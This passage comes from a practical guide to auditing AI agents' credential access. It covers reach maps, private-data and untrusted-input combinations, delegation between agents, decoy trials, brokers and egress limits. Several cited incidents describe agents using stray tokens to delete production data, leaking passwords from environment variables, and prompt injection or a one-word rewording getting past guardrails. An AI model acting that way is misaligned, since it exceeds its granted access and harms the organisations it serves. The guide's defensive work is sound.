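Deleting duplicate keys ranks last here because an agent needs only one copy of a key to use it. A team could easily do it first, though, because the scanner's total would fall from 40 to 6, which would look like progress.

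The ranking depends on the edges being right. If nobody had established whether the runner's role can read the secrets manager, the reach would be between 4 and 6 systems. A second path to the database could also make the best change insufficient. Suppose the hosting token controlled the company's live application instead of its help pages, and the application had its own connection to the production database. Removing workflow editing alone would then leave 4 systems within reach, and revoking the hosting token alone would leave 5. The database would be among them in both cases, so the company would have to make both changes to cut off the agent's access to it.

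Ammann and colleagues use the term "cut set" for a group of changes that separates the attacker from a goal. Trial and error will find one on a small map. With 200 edges, testing each edge alone takes 200 runs and testing every pair takes 19,900, which a computer can easily handle.

### Private data, untrusted input and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together could let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. An instruction planted in that content can make the agent collect the data and send it out. The number of systems an agent can reach doesn't show whether all three conditions are present. In the 2025 attack that began with a malicious GitHub issue, a single MCP server supplied all of them.

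Willison advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on his idea and broadens two of the three properties. Access to sensitive systems counts as well as access to private data, and the ability to change something counts as well as the ability to send information out. An agent may have at most two of the three properties in a session unless it has human approval or another reliable check. Meta's version is better for a map of reach because an attacker who can delete the backups can do harm without receiving any data.

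Neither version would necessarily have flagged the agent at PocketOS. The agent could access and change a sensitive system, but nothing in Crane's account suggests that it had read anything hostile. Meta says its rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

To mark the combination on the map, the assessor can use three labels:

- **P** for each data set or system that would be harmful to disclose or damage
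- **U** for each source that outsiders can write to
- **O** for each place where the agent can send data out or change something that matters

The assessor then checks whether an agent's transitive reach contains all three. Checking only the tools in its settings isn't enough. The shop's sales agent has one tool for querying the database and one for running commands on the server, and neither looks like a way to send mail. But the agent reads customers' comments (U), can read customer records (P), and can add a row to the orders table that makes another program email any text to any address (O).

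On the developer's laptop, removing workflow editing puts the production database out of the agent's reach but leaves the combination in place. The agent can still read private source code and bug reports that strangers may have written, and it can still publish on the help pages. Two agents that can each reach only a few systems can therefore differ greatly in how easily an outsider could steal data through them.

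*When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) shows the limits of automating these labels. It defines ten dangerous combinations of capabilities in agents' skills. One is named after Willison's, but it covers only access to private data and the outward channel. Exposure to untrusted content depends on how someone uses the skill, so the study tests it separately. An assessor of a single agent can label this exposure more easily, since the agent's record already lists the untrusted material it reads.

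The program can also flag a safe agent. Meta allows an agent to browse the web first, then give up outside communication through a one-way switch before it opens internal systems. The agent has all three properties over the course of the session, but it never has internal access and outside communication at the same time. The program treats access as permanent, so it will still report the full combination. The assessor should test whether the agent can reverse the switch, and keep the warning if so.

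### Reach through other agents

When one agent can instruct another, the first gains some of the second's reach. Zentera advises counting everything that either agent can reach, but this can underestimate their combined reach.

Suppose a support agent finds the password for an accounts database in an old ticket but has no route to that database. A reporting agent has the route but no password. Separately, the support agent can reach four systems and the reporting agent three, with one in common, so they cover six in total. If the support agent can send the reporting agent free text, it can pass on the password, and the database becomes the seventh system they can reach. The assessor should therefore put both agents on the same map and run the program once, instead of adding up separate results.

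Some research appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that delegation can only shrink authority. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) limits what an agent may do through a chain of delegation to, at most, the permissions shared by every step. If a user lets one agent read and pay invoices, and that agent lets a second only read them, the second can't pay them. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that no agent further down such a chain can gain authority through it if every step only narrows the grant and a component checks each credential against its limits.

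The proof is sound under its assumptions, but many systems don't meet them. The credential has to state the actual limits instead of a broad scope name, and the component that checks it has to be able to interpret them. Speed apparently isn't an obstacle, since *Access Control for Agentic AI* cites a system that checked 5,400 generated chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per step.

Both rules can be right because they describe different arrangements. The intersection applies to authority that one agent hands to another, while the joint map applies when the second agent uses its own credentials, as it often does. Shamir describes agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio that connect to other systems with the credentials of the person who built them. An employee with few permissions can use such an agent as a confused deputy. Anyone with the link can do the same if the builder also turned off the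 login requirement. A colleague who can edit the agent's instructions has even more influence over it.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this general problem "authority drift", meaning that the permission at the end of a chain is broader, longer-lasting or harder to attribute than the one granted at the start. The assessor can look for it by comparing the first grant with the last credential used. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend recording chains of grants, and such a record would supply many of the edges in the map. Without one, the assessor has to read each agent's settings.

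Agents can also affect each other without exchanging messages. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes one agent that reads sensitive data and writes a file, and another that reads the file and tries to contact the internet. Together they may combine private data, untrusted input and an outward channel, even if neither agent has all three. The paper proposes a control that would keep the file's sensitivity label attached and block the second agent. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), on shared scientific computers, describes a leak spread over three agents whose separate actions all look ordinary. The map needs a "can read" edge for every shared folder, queue and memory, or it will show such agents as unconnected.

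A "can instruct" edge shouldn't always give the first agent everything the second can reach. If the reporting agent accepts only a month and a year and returns a fixed table, the support agent gains only that table and can't pass a password to the reporting agent. The assessor should note on each edge whether it allows free text or only a fixed request, and test any such limit by sending something else.

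### What a single risk score hides

Many companies will want one number for each agent. The usual method rates likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. These ratings are ordinal, meaning they only give an order. A 4 is worse than a 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would multiply "high" by "moderate", and that replacing the words with numbers doesn't make the product meaningful.

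An invented scale shows how much the product can hide.

| Rating | Chance of a loss in a year | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 4 | 10% to 50% | $100,000 to $1,000,000 |

An agent that edits help pages gets 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, and the coding agent on the laptop gets 2 and 4, so both score 8. Multiplying the actual likelihood by the actual impact gives an expected loss of $100 to $5,000 a year for the first agent and $100 to $10,000 for the second. The same score of 8 can cover expected losses that differ by a factor of 100. It also doesn't distinguish frequent small losses, which a company can absorb, from a single loss that might close it.

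Multiplying impact by frequency can also rank risks in the wrong order. Krisper compares a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week, or 26 litres a year, with a plane that leaks 100 litres every half-year, or about 200 litres a year. On his scales the car scores 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, which gives 6. The plane scores 4 for impact, but the frequency scale has no value for half-yearly, so the assessor has to round. Rounding down to "yearly" gives the plane 4, which ranks it below the car, while rounding up to "monthly" gives it 8, which ranks it above.

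Scales that include zero are worse. A team that gives an agent 0 for likelihood because it has never had an incident gets a risk of 0, even if the agent can delete the production database.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that typical tables of likelihood and impact can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on such a table can be worse than random. That pattern seems plausible for agents, since companies often watch their most powerful agents more closely.

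Krisper would replace the tables with estimates in real quantities that include ranges. Cox asks only for caution and an explanation of the judgments behind each rating. Krisper's advice is hard to follow for agents because data is lacking on how often access leads to loss. A range of 0.1% to 50% would be honest, but too wide to help anyone choose between two agents.

Newer schemes for agents avoid some of these problems. Lakera's *Agent Risk Assessment*, the documentation of a commercial product, uses the rule "Combinations escalate; scores do not sum", so several medium findings can make a critical one. It also shows which factors produced the rating. But it works from an agent's configuration and components, so it would probably miss a token in an unrelated file, like the one at PocketOS. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, scores agents by starting from a standard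 vulnerability score and adjusting it for ten features of agents. Its documentation includes a caveat about treating ordinal ratings as if the steps between them were equal.

Even the number of reachable systems, as a single score, has the same weakness. Suppose a second coding agent also reaches 6 systems, but through 6 separate keys on its own laptop. Removing workflow editing cuts the first agent's reach from 6 to 3, while removing any one key cuts the second agent's reach by only one, so its owner might do better to move it to a container that holds only the keys it needs. A company with 500 agents can reasonably use a rough score to decide which to map first, but it will need the maps to decide what to change.

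## Removing access that is not needed and testing again

Most agents could do their jobs with much less access than the map of reach shows. To decide what to remove, the assessor compares the map with what the agent has done and what its owner needs it to do. Each change needs a new test, because settings that look right may leave the old access in place.

### Comparing reach with use

An agent's past use appears in several records, none of them complete.

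| Record | What it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the database, cloud provider or other service | What each principal did and when | Which program acted, if several share the principal; reads, if the service logs only changes |
| Tool-call records | Each tool the agent ran and the values it supplied | What a script did after the agent started it |
| Transcripts | What the model read and wrote | Sessions that someone has deleted |

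The period covered matters as much as the type of record. If a job needs some access on one day a year, and that day is equally likely to be any day, a 90-day log has about a 25% chance of showing it (90 ÷ 365). An assessor who removes all access that does not appear in the log could prevent the company from preparing its annual accounts or restoring a backup in an emergency. Asking the owner about yearly and emergency tasks before removing anything can help avoid this.

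Here is an invented comparison for the shop's sales agent over twelve months.

| Access | Times used | Does the job need it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | 52 | Yes | Keep |
| Read the product list | 1, in January | Yes, for the annual summary | Keep |
| Add or change rows in any table | 0 | No | Remove |
| Delete backups | 1, in the assessor's own test | No | Revoke the storage key |
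| Read settings files in the developer's home folder | 3 | No | Move the agent to its own account |

A count of uses is not enough to decide which access the agent needs. The agent needs the product list, though it used it only once. It never needed the settings files, which it opened three times when the database was slow to respond.

If nobody knows whether the job needs a permission, the owner can suspend the permission instead of deleting it and wait through a full business year. It is often better to remove emergency access from the agent and have a person grant it for a few hours when needed.

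### An assistant that exposed passwords over ten sessions

An agent can expose credentials without using them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which an AI coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant then read all of the computer's environment variables instead and leaked working passwords. Over ten sessions, it repeatedly read entire configuration files, exposing production passwords and tokens for a human resources system.

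The story probably comes from NordLayer, a network security company. TechRadar published it with tags for NordLayer and its product AI Scout, which Udinmwen had already covered in October in *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI* (2026). Foroudian (2026) writes in *AI Scout* that the software monitors coding agents and checks prompts for credentials before they leave the computer, so NordLayer has a commercial interest in stories like this one. The tags don't prove that NordLayer supplied the account, and one case can't show how often such leaks happen. The assistant's admission adds little, for the same reason as the one at PocketOS.

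The behaviour is still plausible. A program that needs one setting can request it by name, but printing all the settings is quicker when the name is unknown. The printed values then enter the model's context and usually reach the model provider too.

An assessor who checked only the human resources system's log would have found no sign of this, because that log shows a token only when someone uses it. The assistant's transcripts would show the exposure. For each credential, the assessor should therefore record separately whether the agent has read it and whether the agent has used it.

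Telling the assistant to stop would probably not have helped for long. Many agents start each session with no memory of the last one, so a warning in one session has no effect in the next unless the program saves it. Removing the human resources tokens from the computer's environment would have worked in all ten sessions.

### Cleaning up the records

Usage records often contain copies of the credentials that the assessor is trying to remove. Apiiro searched public repositories and found 1,122 secrets in the local settings file where Claude Code saves approved commands. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that Apiiro found another 1,160 in old versions of files, shared settings and uploaded transcripts. Cleaning only the local settings file could therefore have missed about half of the secrets.

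Stored records also played a part in a break-in at Cursor in November. Foma (2026) summarises the company's account on the blog bokonon.ai. Cursor had given Fireworks, a company that runs AI models, an access key, which was exposed on Fireworks' side. An attacker used it to copy records of coding agents' sessions, most of them from 2025. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had unredacted credentials in those records, but the attacker used them to get into other online services and then Cursor's internal systems. The attacker finally put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 users could have received it over about eleven hours.

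Foma argues that a program should remove credentials when it writes a record, because a later scan finds them only after they have been on disk for a while. That is the better design, though old records still need a scan. Kenney and colleagues suggest removing login headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses, while keeping the name of the connector, the decision to allow or refuse the request, and an identifier that links related entries. An assessor can use those fields to compare what an agent can reach with what it has used, without seeing a key.

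### Trials with a decoy

Past records don't show what an agent would do in a situation it hasn't met. The assessor can create such a situation by blocking a task and leaving a decoy credential where the agent can find it.

For the shop, the assessor makes a copy of the office server and gives the sales agent an expired database password. A settings file in the same folder contains the decoy, a cloud key for a user with no permissions. Any request made with this key triggers an alert but can't do damage. The assessor asks for the usual weekly summary and records whether the agent reads the decoy, tries to use it, or reports that its password has failed. Then the assessor restores the copy to its original state and starts again.

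The assessor should use the decoy once before the trials to check that the alert works. Even a working alert will not arrive if a firewall stops the agent's request before it reaches the cloud provider. The tool-call record will still show the attempt, which should count as use of the decoy.

Agents often read decoys, at least when the task points towards them. The blogger Roleke put realistic fake secrets in six software projects, ran coding agents on them in containers, and logged every message to the model providers. When the prompt asked the agents to look around the code and help with setup, every agent leaked at least one secret in every project on every run.

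That prompt practically invites an agent to open configuration files, as Roleke acknowledges. "Leaked" also means that a secret appeared in a message to the model provider, which doesn't show that an agent would have logged in with it. In another test, which the newsletter tl;dr sec summarises, Itay Yashar of the security company Varonis used classic phishing techniques to get an OpenClaw agent to give away made-up AWS keys and customer data. A blocked task instead tests whether an agent will take a credential without permission when nobody has tried to trick it.

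### What sixty clean trials establish

Suppose the shop's agent never tries the decoy in 60 independent trials. The formula used for the payroll folders gives the highest rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

u = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

The agent could therefore still use a stray key in about one blocked run in 20. At that rate, an agent that was blocked once a week would have about a 93% chance of using a stray key at least once in a year. Establishing a lower limit would require many more trials.

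| Trials without use of the decoy | Highest compatible rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If the agent tries the decoy in 3 of the 60 trials, the observed rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 14%. An owner hardly needs the interval in that case, because the trials have already shown that the agent will try the decoy, and the sensible response is to remove the keys it could find.

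The assessor also has to count the trials in which the agent saw the decoy. If the shop's agent opened the settings file in only 20 of the 60 trials, the result is weak evidence of its restraint, because only those 20 trials tested it. The limit for runs in which the agent sees a key rises to 13.9%. The 4.9% limit still applies to blocked runs as a whole, as long as real keys are about as easy to find as the decoy was.

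Making the trials independent is harder than it looks. An agent that keeps notes between runs may remember the decoy, so the assessor must clear its memory each time. Repeating one prompt 60 times tests only that wording. Running six wordings ten times each also gives 60 trials, but if the wording largely determines what the agent does, they provide little more information than six trials would. Six trials without a failure are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 39%.

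Small changes in wording can greatly affect the result. GitGuardian reports that changing one word in the prompt got past GitHub's guardrails in an attack known as GitLost. The model, its instructions, the tools and the decoy's location may also affect the result, so the 4.9% applies only to the combination tested. A provider can update a model without changing its name, so the record should include the exact version where the provider discloses it.

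### What each remedy removes

The remedies differ in which part of the reach they cut, and most owners will need several.

| Remedy | What it cuts | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting copies | The chance that the agent or a thief finds the key on the host | A working key, and every copy the search missed |
| Revoking the credential | Everything the key opened, from any machine | Other keys for the same principal, and sometimes tokens already issued |
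| Narrowing permissions | Particular data or actions, for the agent and for a thief | Misuse of whatever the agent may still do |
| Shortening lifetimes | The time in which a stolen copy works | Misuse before expiry, and renewal with a refresh token |
| Giving the agent its own identity | Access that belongs to a person or another program | Whatever the new identity may do |
| Using a credential broker | The agent's ability to read or copy the key | Every request the broker allows |
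| Limiting egress | Connections from the agent's host | Stolen keys used elsewhere, and misuse of allowed destinations |

The map shows which combination is worth the effort. On the coding agent's laptop, deleting 34 duplicate keys would not have changed what the agent could reach.

### Deleting copies and revoking keys

Deletion works only if it removes every copy. Suppose a key exists in eight places, close to the average in the Shai-Hulud 2 data, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all eight is:

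0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

To have a 95% chance of finding every copy, the search would need about a 99.4% chance of finding each one. This assumes that the search misses copies independently. Real misses tend to cluster, since a scanner that doesn't cover transcripts will miss every copy there. The more they cluster, the better the chance of finding every copy, up to 90% if the scanner always finds either all of them or none.

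Some copies will be on other machines or in other people's messages. GitGuardian found that about 28% of incidents began entirely outside code repositories, in places such as the chat service Slack and the document system Confluence. These incidents were 13 percentage points more likely to be critical than those involving secrets found only in code. Deleting copies on the agent's host is still worthwhile, but it should follow revocation, so that any missed copy no longer works.

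Owners often never revoke a leaked key. GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and over 64% in January 2026. Owners therefore disabled only about one in twelve of the still-working keys during that year. At that pace, halving the number that remain would take nearly eight years. Some of these keys may open nothing of value, but four years is plenty of time for a leaked key to reach someone who wants to use it.

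On 28 December 2025, about a month after the main outbreak of Shai-Hulud 2, Wiz checked the stolen credentials and found that the cleanup was only partial, even though the theft was well known.

| Credential | Share revoked | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | Over 95% | Dozens |
| npm tokens | Over 90% | About a dozen |
| Cloud credentials | About 50% | Hundreds of long-lived keys |
| Keys for AI services | Low | Over 200 |
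| Keys for Slack, Cloudflare and similar services | Low | Dozens |

Wiz credits both the victims and the platforms with dealing quickly with code-hosting tokens. GitHub and npm were at the centre of the attack, so their tokens were the obvious ones to replace first. The cloud keys probably came from files and environment variables, because the malware's separate attempt to collect cloud secrets had failed. Wiz sells cloud security, which gives it a reason to stress the cloud figure, but it is believable that cloud keys were dealt with more slowly.

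High percentages can also mislead, since a single surviving token may be as powerful as the one stolen from Trust Wallet.

A replacement key can also be stolen if the machine is still infected. From 25 November to 24 December, Wiz saw 100 to 200 newly compromised repositories a day. More than 90% of these infections came from a malicious version of one code editor extension. The registry withdrew that version on 26 November and went back to an earlier one, but editors that already had the malicious version kept it because there was no newer version to install. The infections almost stopped after the extension's developers published a clean version with a higher number.

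The owner should clean the machine first, then create the new key, switch the programs that need it to the new key, and revoke the old one. The assessor then tries the old key to confirm that it fails. The assessor should also separately test any access tokens issued with the old key, since some services accept them until they expire.

### Narrower, shorter and separate access

Narrowing a key's permissions is the only one of these remedies that limits both the agent and a thief while the key still works. The shop's new database account can read two tables and change nothing. Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing, so that an agent with a read-only task cannot write. They would also require a person's approval for transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, privilege changes, bulk exports, production changes and expensive requests. Approval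 leaves the permission in place, so the protection depends on how well that person reviews the requests.

A narrow key isn't always available. Developers would ideally use a test credential on their own machines and keep the production key elsewhere, but eve.gd (2026) calls this naive because smaller and custom-built services may have no test mode. An agent helping develop software for such a service may need the real key. The owner can then put a simple broker between the agent and the service, a small program that forwards only requests to read data.

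Short lifetimes help most with forgotten keys. The token that the agent found at PocketOS was left over from work on web domains, and it would have been useless to the agent if it had expired on the day of that work. A short lifetime does not stop an agent that gets a new token for every task and misuses it within a minute.

Giving the agent its own identity avoids the problems of a shared account and makes the other remedies easier to apply. But if an administrator copies the old account's permissions to the new one, the agent's access stays the same and only the name in the log changes.

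### The case for credential brokers

A model can repeat any key it reads, a weakness that a broker addresses and the other remedies leave. *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (Dodds, 2026) describes one such broker, Kody. The agent writes a placeholder where the key would go, and Kody's gateway replaces it with the real key only in requests to hosts the user has approved. The transcript contains only the placeholder, so a break-in like the one at Cursor would not give the attacker a key to log in with.

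Dodds argues that an instruction never to reveal secrets fails as soon as some text gets the model to ignore it, while a key that was never in the model's context can't leak from there. Dodds is promoting Kody, but the argument is sound, provided the owner also removes the old keys from the host.

Kenney and colleagues rated eight threats with and without Corvic's own broker. They multiplied likelihood by impact, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

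| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Credential discovered where the agent runs | 20 | 4 |
| Over-privileged connector | 20 | 15 |
| Theft and reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leakage through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Misconfigured connector | 9 | 6 |

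The researchers acknowledge that these numbers are their own judgments, not measurements. Their probes found no credential inside the sandbox, which supports the low rating for discovery, but the researchers didn't calculate the 4 from those results. The ratings are also ordinal, so the fall from 20 to 4 doesn't mean that the broker removes 80% of the risk. Corvic has an obvious interest in reporting large reductions.

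The order of the reductions is more useful than their sizes. The broker helps most against someone finding and copying a key, and does little about a key that allows too much. A fall from 20 to 15 takes only one step on one scale, such as likelihood going from 4 to 3 while impact stays at 5. The researchers deserve credit for publishing such a poor result for their own product, and their explanation that storing a token in a vault doesn't change what the provider lets it do is convincing.

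At PocketOS, a broker holding the same token would have forwarded the request to delete the volume if Railway was an approved host and nothing checked the action. Dodds concedes that the token's scope was broader than needed and that this was a separate problem. GitGuardian makes the same point about GitLost, where the attacker never had the credential and only influenced an agent that could already read the repositories.

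A broker also puts many credentials in one place. Kenney and colleagues note that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their hosted applications, and advised them to replace their keys. An owner who adopts a broker should add it to the map as a separate system and find out who can administer it.

The researchers propose replacing the judgments with measurements by running an established prompt injection benchmark against agents that use the vault. An owner can run a similar, smaller test by running the decoy trials with and without the broker, and by asking the agent to perform a forbidden action through the broker.

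### Limiting egress

NVIDIA recommends blocking all outgoing traffic by default and allowing only the few destinations that the agent's expected tasks require. It adds that the controls should apply at every network boundary the agent touches and that the agent must not be able to change them, which rules out a firewall setting in a file the agent can edit.

Egress limits can stop an agent from using a key that the search for credentials missed, so they are a good second line of defence. They can't stop secrets from reaching the model provider, because the agent has to contact the provider to work. In the November case, a strict list of allowed destinations would still have let the passwords leave in the assistant's messages, and only keeping the passwords out of the model's context would have prevented that.

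### Testing again

After the changes, the assessor repeats the checks that found the problem, from the agent's account and host. Here are invented results for the shop, where the agent now runs in a container with its own database account and a firewall.

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Live credentials the agent can read | 3 | 1 |
| Database tables it can change | All | None |
| Marked backups it can delete | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
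| Upload to a second account at the storage provider | Worked | Failed |
| Made-up name reaches the shop's name server | Yes | Yes |
| Weekly summary | Worked | Worked |

The firewall blocks connections but not DNS lookups, so data can still leave through those lookups until the shop adds a filter. The test in the last row checks whether the agent can still do its job. Without it, a broken agent would look safe, and the developer would probably fix it later by restoring the old password.

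Later changes to the agent call for different checks.

| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| New tool | Which credentials the tool can read, where it can connect, and whether it completes the combination of private data, untrusted input and a way out |
| New model or new instructions | The decoy trials, and a search of new transcripts for credentials |
| New MCP server | The server's credentials, their permissions, its network access and who can write to the data it returns |
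| New owner | The agent's purpose, the approvals, and any access that still depends on the previous owner's account |
| New credential or wider permission | What the key opens, followed by a new run of the map |
| New host or network rule | The search for credentials and the connection tests |

A new model doesn't change which files the agent's account can open or what its keys allow, so checks of those permissions can wait unless the agent program changed too. But it can change how readily the agent searches for files and keys, so the results of earlier decoy trials are no longer reliable.

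An agent's reach can also grow when the agent itself has not changed, for example when a colleague shares a folder or an administrator adds a principal to a group. The assessor should therefore repeat the main checks on a schedule, perhaps every three months for an agent that can touch customer data. Kenney and colleagues also suggest rehearsing revocation, expiry and an employee's departure. An owner who has practised revoking a key will know how long it takes and which programs stop.

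The report should give the date and the agent's version, model, instructions, account and host. It should also list the places the assessor searched and those left out. Each count of secrets should state whether it includes duplicate copies and dead keys. The report should label each finding as confirmed, inferred or not determined. For trials, it should give the number of runs, the number in which the agent saw the decoy, and the number of wordings used. It should also name anyone who sells a remedy it recommends.

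For the shop, the main finding might read: "On 4 December 2026, the sales agent could read one live credential, which gives read-only access to two tables. Data could still leave through DNS lookups, and the manager has accepted this risk until 15 January. In 60 blocked runs with one prompt, the agent saw the decoy in only 20 and never tried it. These results no longer apply if the model, tools, MCP servers or owner change."
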